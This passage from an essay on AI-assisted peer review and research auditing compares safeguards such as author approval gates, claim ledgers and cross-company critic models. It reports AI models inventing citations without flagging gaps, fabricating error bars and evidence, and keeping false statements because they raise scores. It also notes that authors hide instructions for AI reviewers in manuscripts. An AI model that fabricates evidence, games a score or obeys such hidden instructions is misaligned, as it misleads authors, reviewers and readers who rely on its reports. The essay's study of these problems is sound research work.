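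A rerun can also confirm a badly designed test. If someone reran the original classifier code with the same seed, they would get 84.1% and 82.9% again, and the paper's claim would appear to hold. They would need to use new seeds to find that the gap was mostly luck. FactReview's rules call for repeated runs when a paper reports no uncertainty, but the system retrains models only for central claims that fit the budget. Evaluating the authors' saved models would return the original numbers even if those were due to chance.

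### Studies that cannot be rerun from files

Code can repeat the analysis of a trial's patient data, but not the trial itself. *AutoResearch AI* concludes that automation is most credible where results are structured, executable and quick to verify, and less credible where claims involve physical experiments, slow validation or ethical limits. Robots may slightly extend the range of work that can be repeated automatically. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot that chose and carried out its own experiments on yeast genes. A laboratory with similar equipment could repeat such work from a precise protocol, but robots can't repeat a drug trial or a field study of a particular drought.

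When an automated checker audits a study that estimates a policy's effects, it can only read what the researchers wrote. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested such a checker on studies of climate policies, which depend on assumptions, for instance that regions with and without a policy would otherwise have developed alike. On real papers, the system answered "unknown" in about 40% of its judgements because its search hadn't found the relevant passage. It rated roughly 44% as high risk, and there were too few human ratings to tell whether that was fair. Some of these ratings were probably wrong, because when the search returned a passage on a related topic, the system reported the evidence as missing and rated the risk high. An "unknown" is more useful than a false alarm, but a person still has to read the paper.

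### Leaving approval to the author

Another approach limits what the AI may decide. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) proposes a set of instructions that makes ChatGPT, Claude or similar models stop at eight gates during the writing process. Seven require the author to approve the scope, literature, method, evidence, claims, each section and the final release, and the other lets the author overrule the AI reviewer. The AI reviewer can point out gaps and recommend changes, but it can't approve anything. Every reported number must be traceable to a source or a result file.

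This should prevent a revision loop from keeping a false statement just because it raised the score. Jha and colleagues tested one part of the system, its citation rules. They asked two commercial models to write about real arXiv papers, pressed them to cover more than the supplied sources did, and automatically looked up every citation. Without the rules, the models invented up to 25% of their citations and never reported a gap. With the rules, they invented none and left placeholders, much as RebuttalAgent writes "TBD".

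The test shows that strict instructions work for citations, which a program can look up. It didn't test the approval gates, because no author had to approve anything. Jha and colleagues leave the full evaluation of reported results and evidence-bound revision to future work. Eight approvals take time, and an author with an hour left before a deadline may approve everything without checking. The gates also don't protect against authors who want the invented error bar, because those authors approve it themselves.

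### Publishing a record beside the paper

Most of these checks would be easier if papers came with a machine-readable record. For the classifier paper, the record would link the claim "outperforms the baseline" to the runs behind it, with their seeds, code version and results. A program could then detect that the record lists one run of each system and that the "± 0.3" in Reply B has no source.

*Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a way to stop authors from leaving awkward claims out of such a record. Before they start writing, they set criteria for which sentences need an entry. A simple program later marks every sentence that meets the criteria but has no entry. The program can miss claims with unusual wording, so people have to check a sample by hand.

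*CrossAudit* (2026) keeps the rules and a ledger of the checks in the same version-controlled folder as the research. It requires a critic model from a different company than the model that did the work. This addresses the weakness that the workflow audit found, where one judgment both sets the goal and confirms success. The public version doesn't save the full exchanges with the models, and it relies on the critic's own report of which company made it. Nobody can replay the process exactly, because language models respond differently each time.

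*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) represents research as a knowledge graph that an agent can execute. Its test used part of PaperBench Code-Dev, so it evaluated the code but not the results.

Keeping a record takes work throughout a project, and clinical researchers often can't publish patient data. A record can also be false, because a system that invents an error bar can invent the runs behind it. The experiment software should therefore write the entries automatically, in a record that the model writing the paper can't edit. *AI Review Is a Systemic Risk to Peer Review*, a position paper at ICML 2026, proposes a ledger of individual claims supported by a blockchain, a shared log that is very hard to alter later. The ledger would reveal tampering with an entry, but not that an entry was false from the start.

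### Should conferences wait?

AI review is already in routine use, but few of these safeguards are. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to stop automating peer review until researchers have evaluated it rigorously. Their experiment supports this position, since a reviewer whose scores rise by 0.45 points after a rewording is a poor judge of research. AI reviewers can also fabricate evidence, and authors can hide instructions to them in a manuscript, according to the ICML position paper.

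The main reply is that many authors get no timely feedback. Well-connected researchers can ask colleagues to read a draft, but a student without those contacts may wait months for a first review. In the randomized arXiv experiment, AI feedback had its clearest effect on early-career authors and those outside the mainly English-speaking research regions. AAAI's AI reviews cost less than a dollar per paper, so price is hardly an obstacle.

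The two sides are partly talking about different uses. The evidence against AI scores is a strong reason to keep them out of acceptance decisions, where a mistake harms an author who can't easily correct it. It is a much weaker reason to withhold private comments before submission, which an author can check and ignore. However, inexperienced authors have the most to gain from such comments and are the least able to recognise a false one.

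Waiting also has a practical problem, because some of the best evaluations came from using the systems. The trials at ICLR 2025 and ICML 2026, for example, showed how little the AI tools changed scores and acceptance rates. They didn't measure whether the papers became more accurate, but a future trial could. A conference could give AI feedback to a random half of its authors and then run the code behind a sample of papers from both halves. At FactReview's prices, checking 1,000 papers would cost perhaps $14,000. If the tool's success rate held, fewer than 300 would yield usable evidence, mostly papers whose authors had kept their code in good order.
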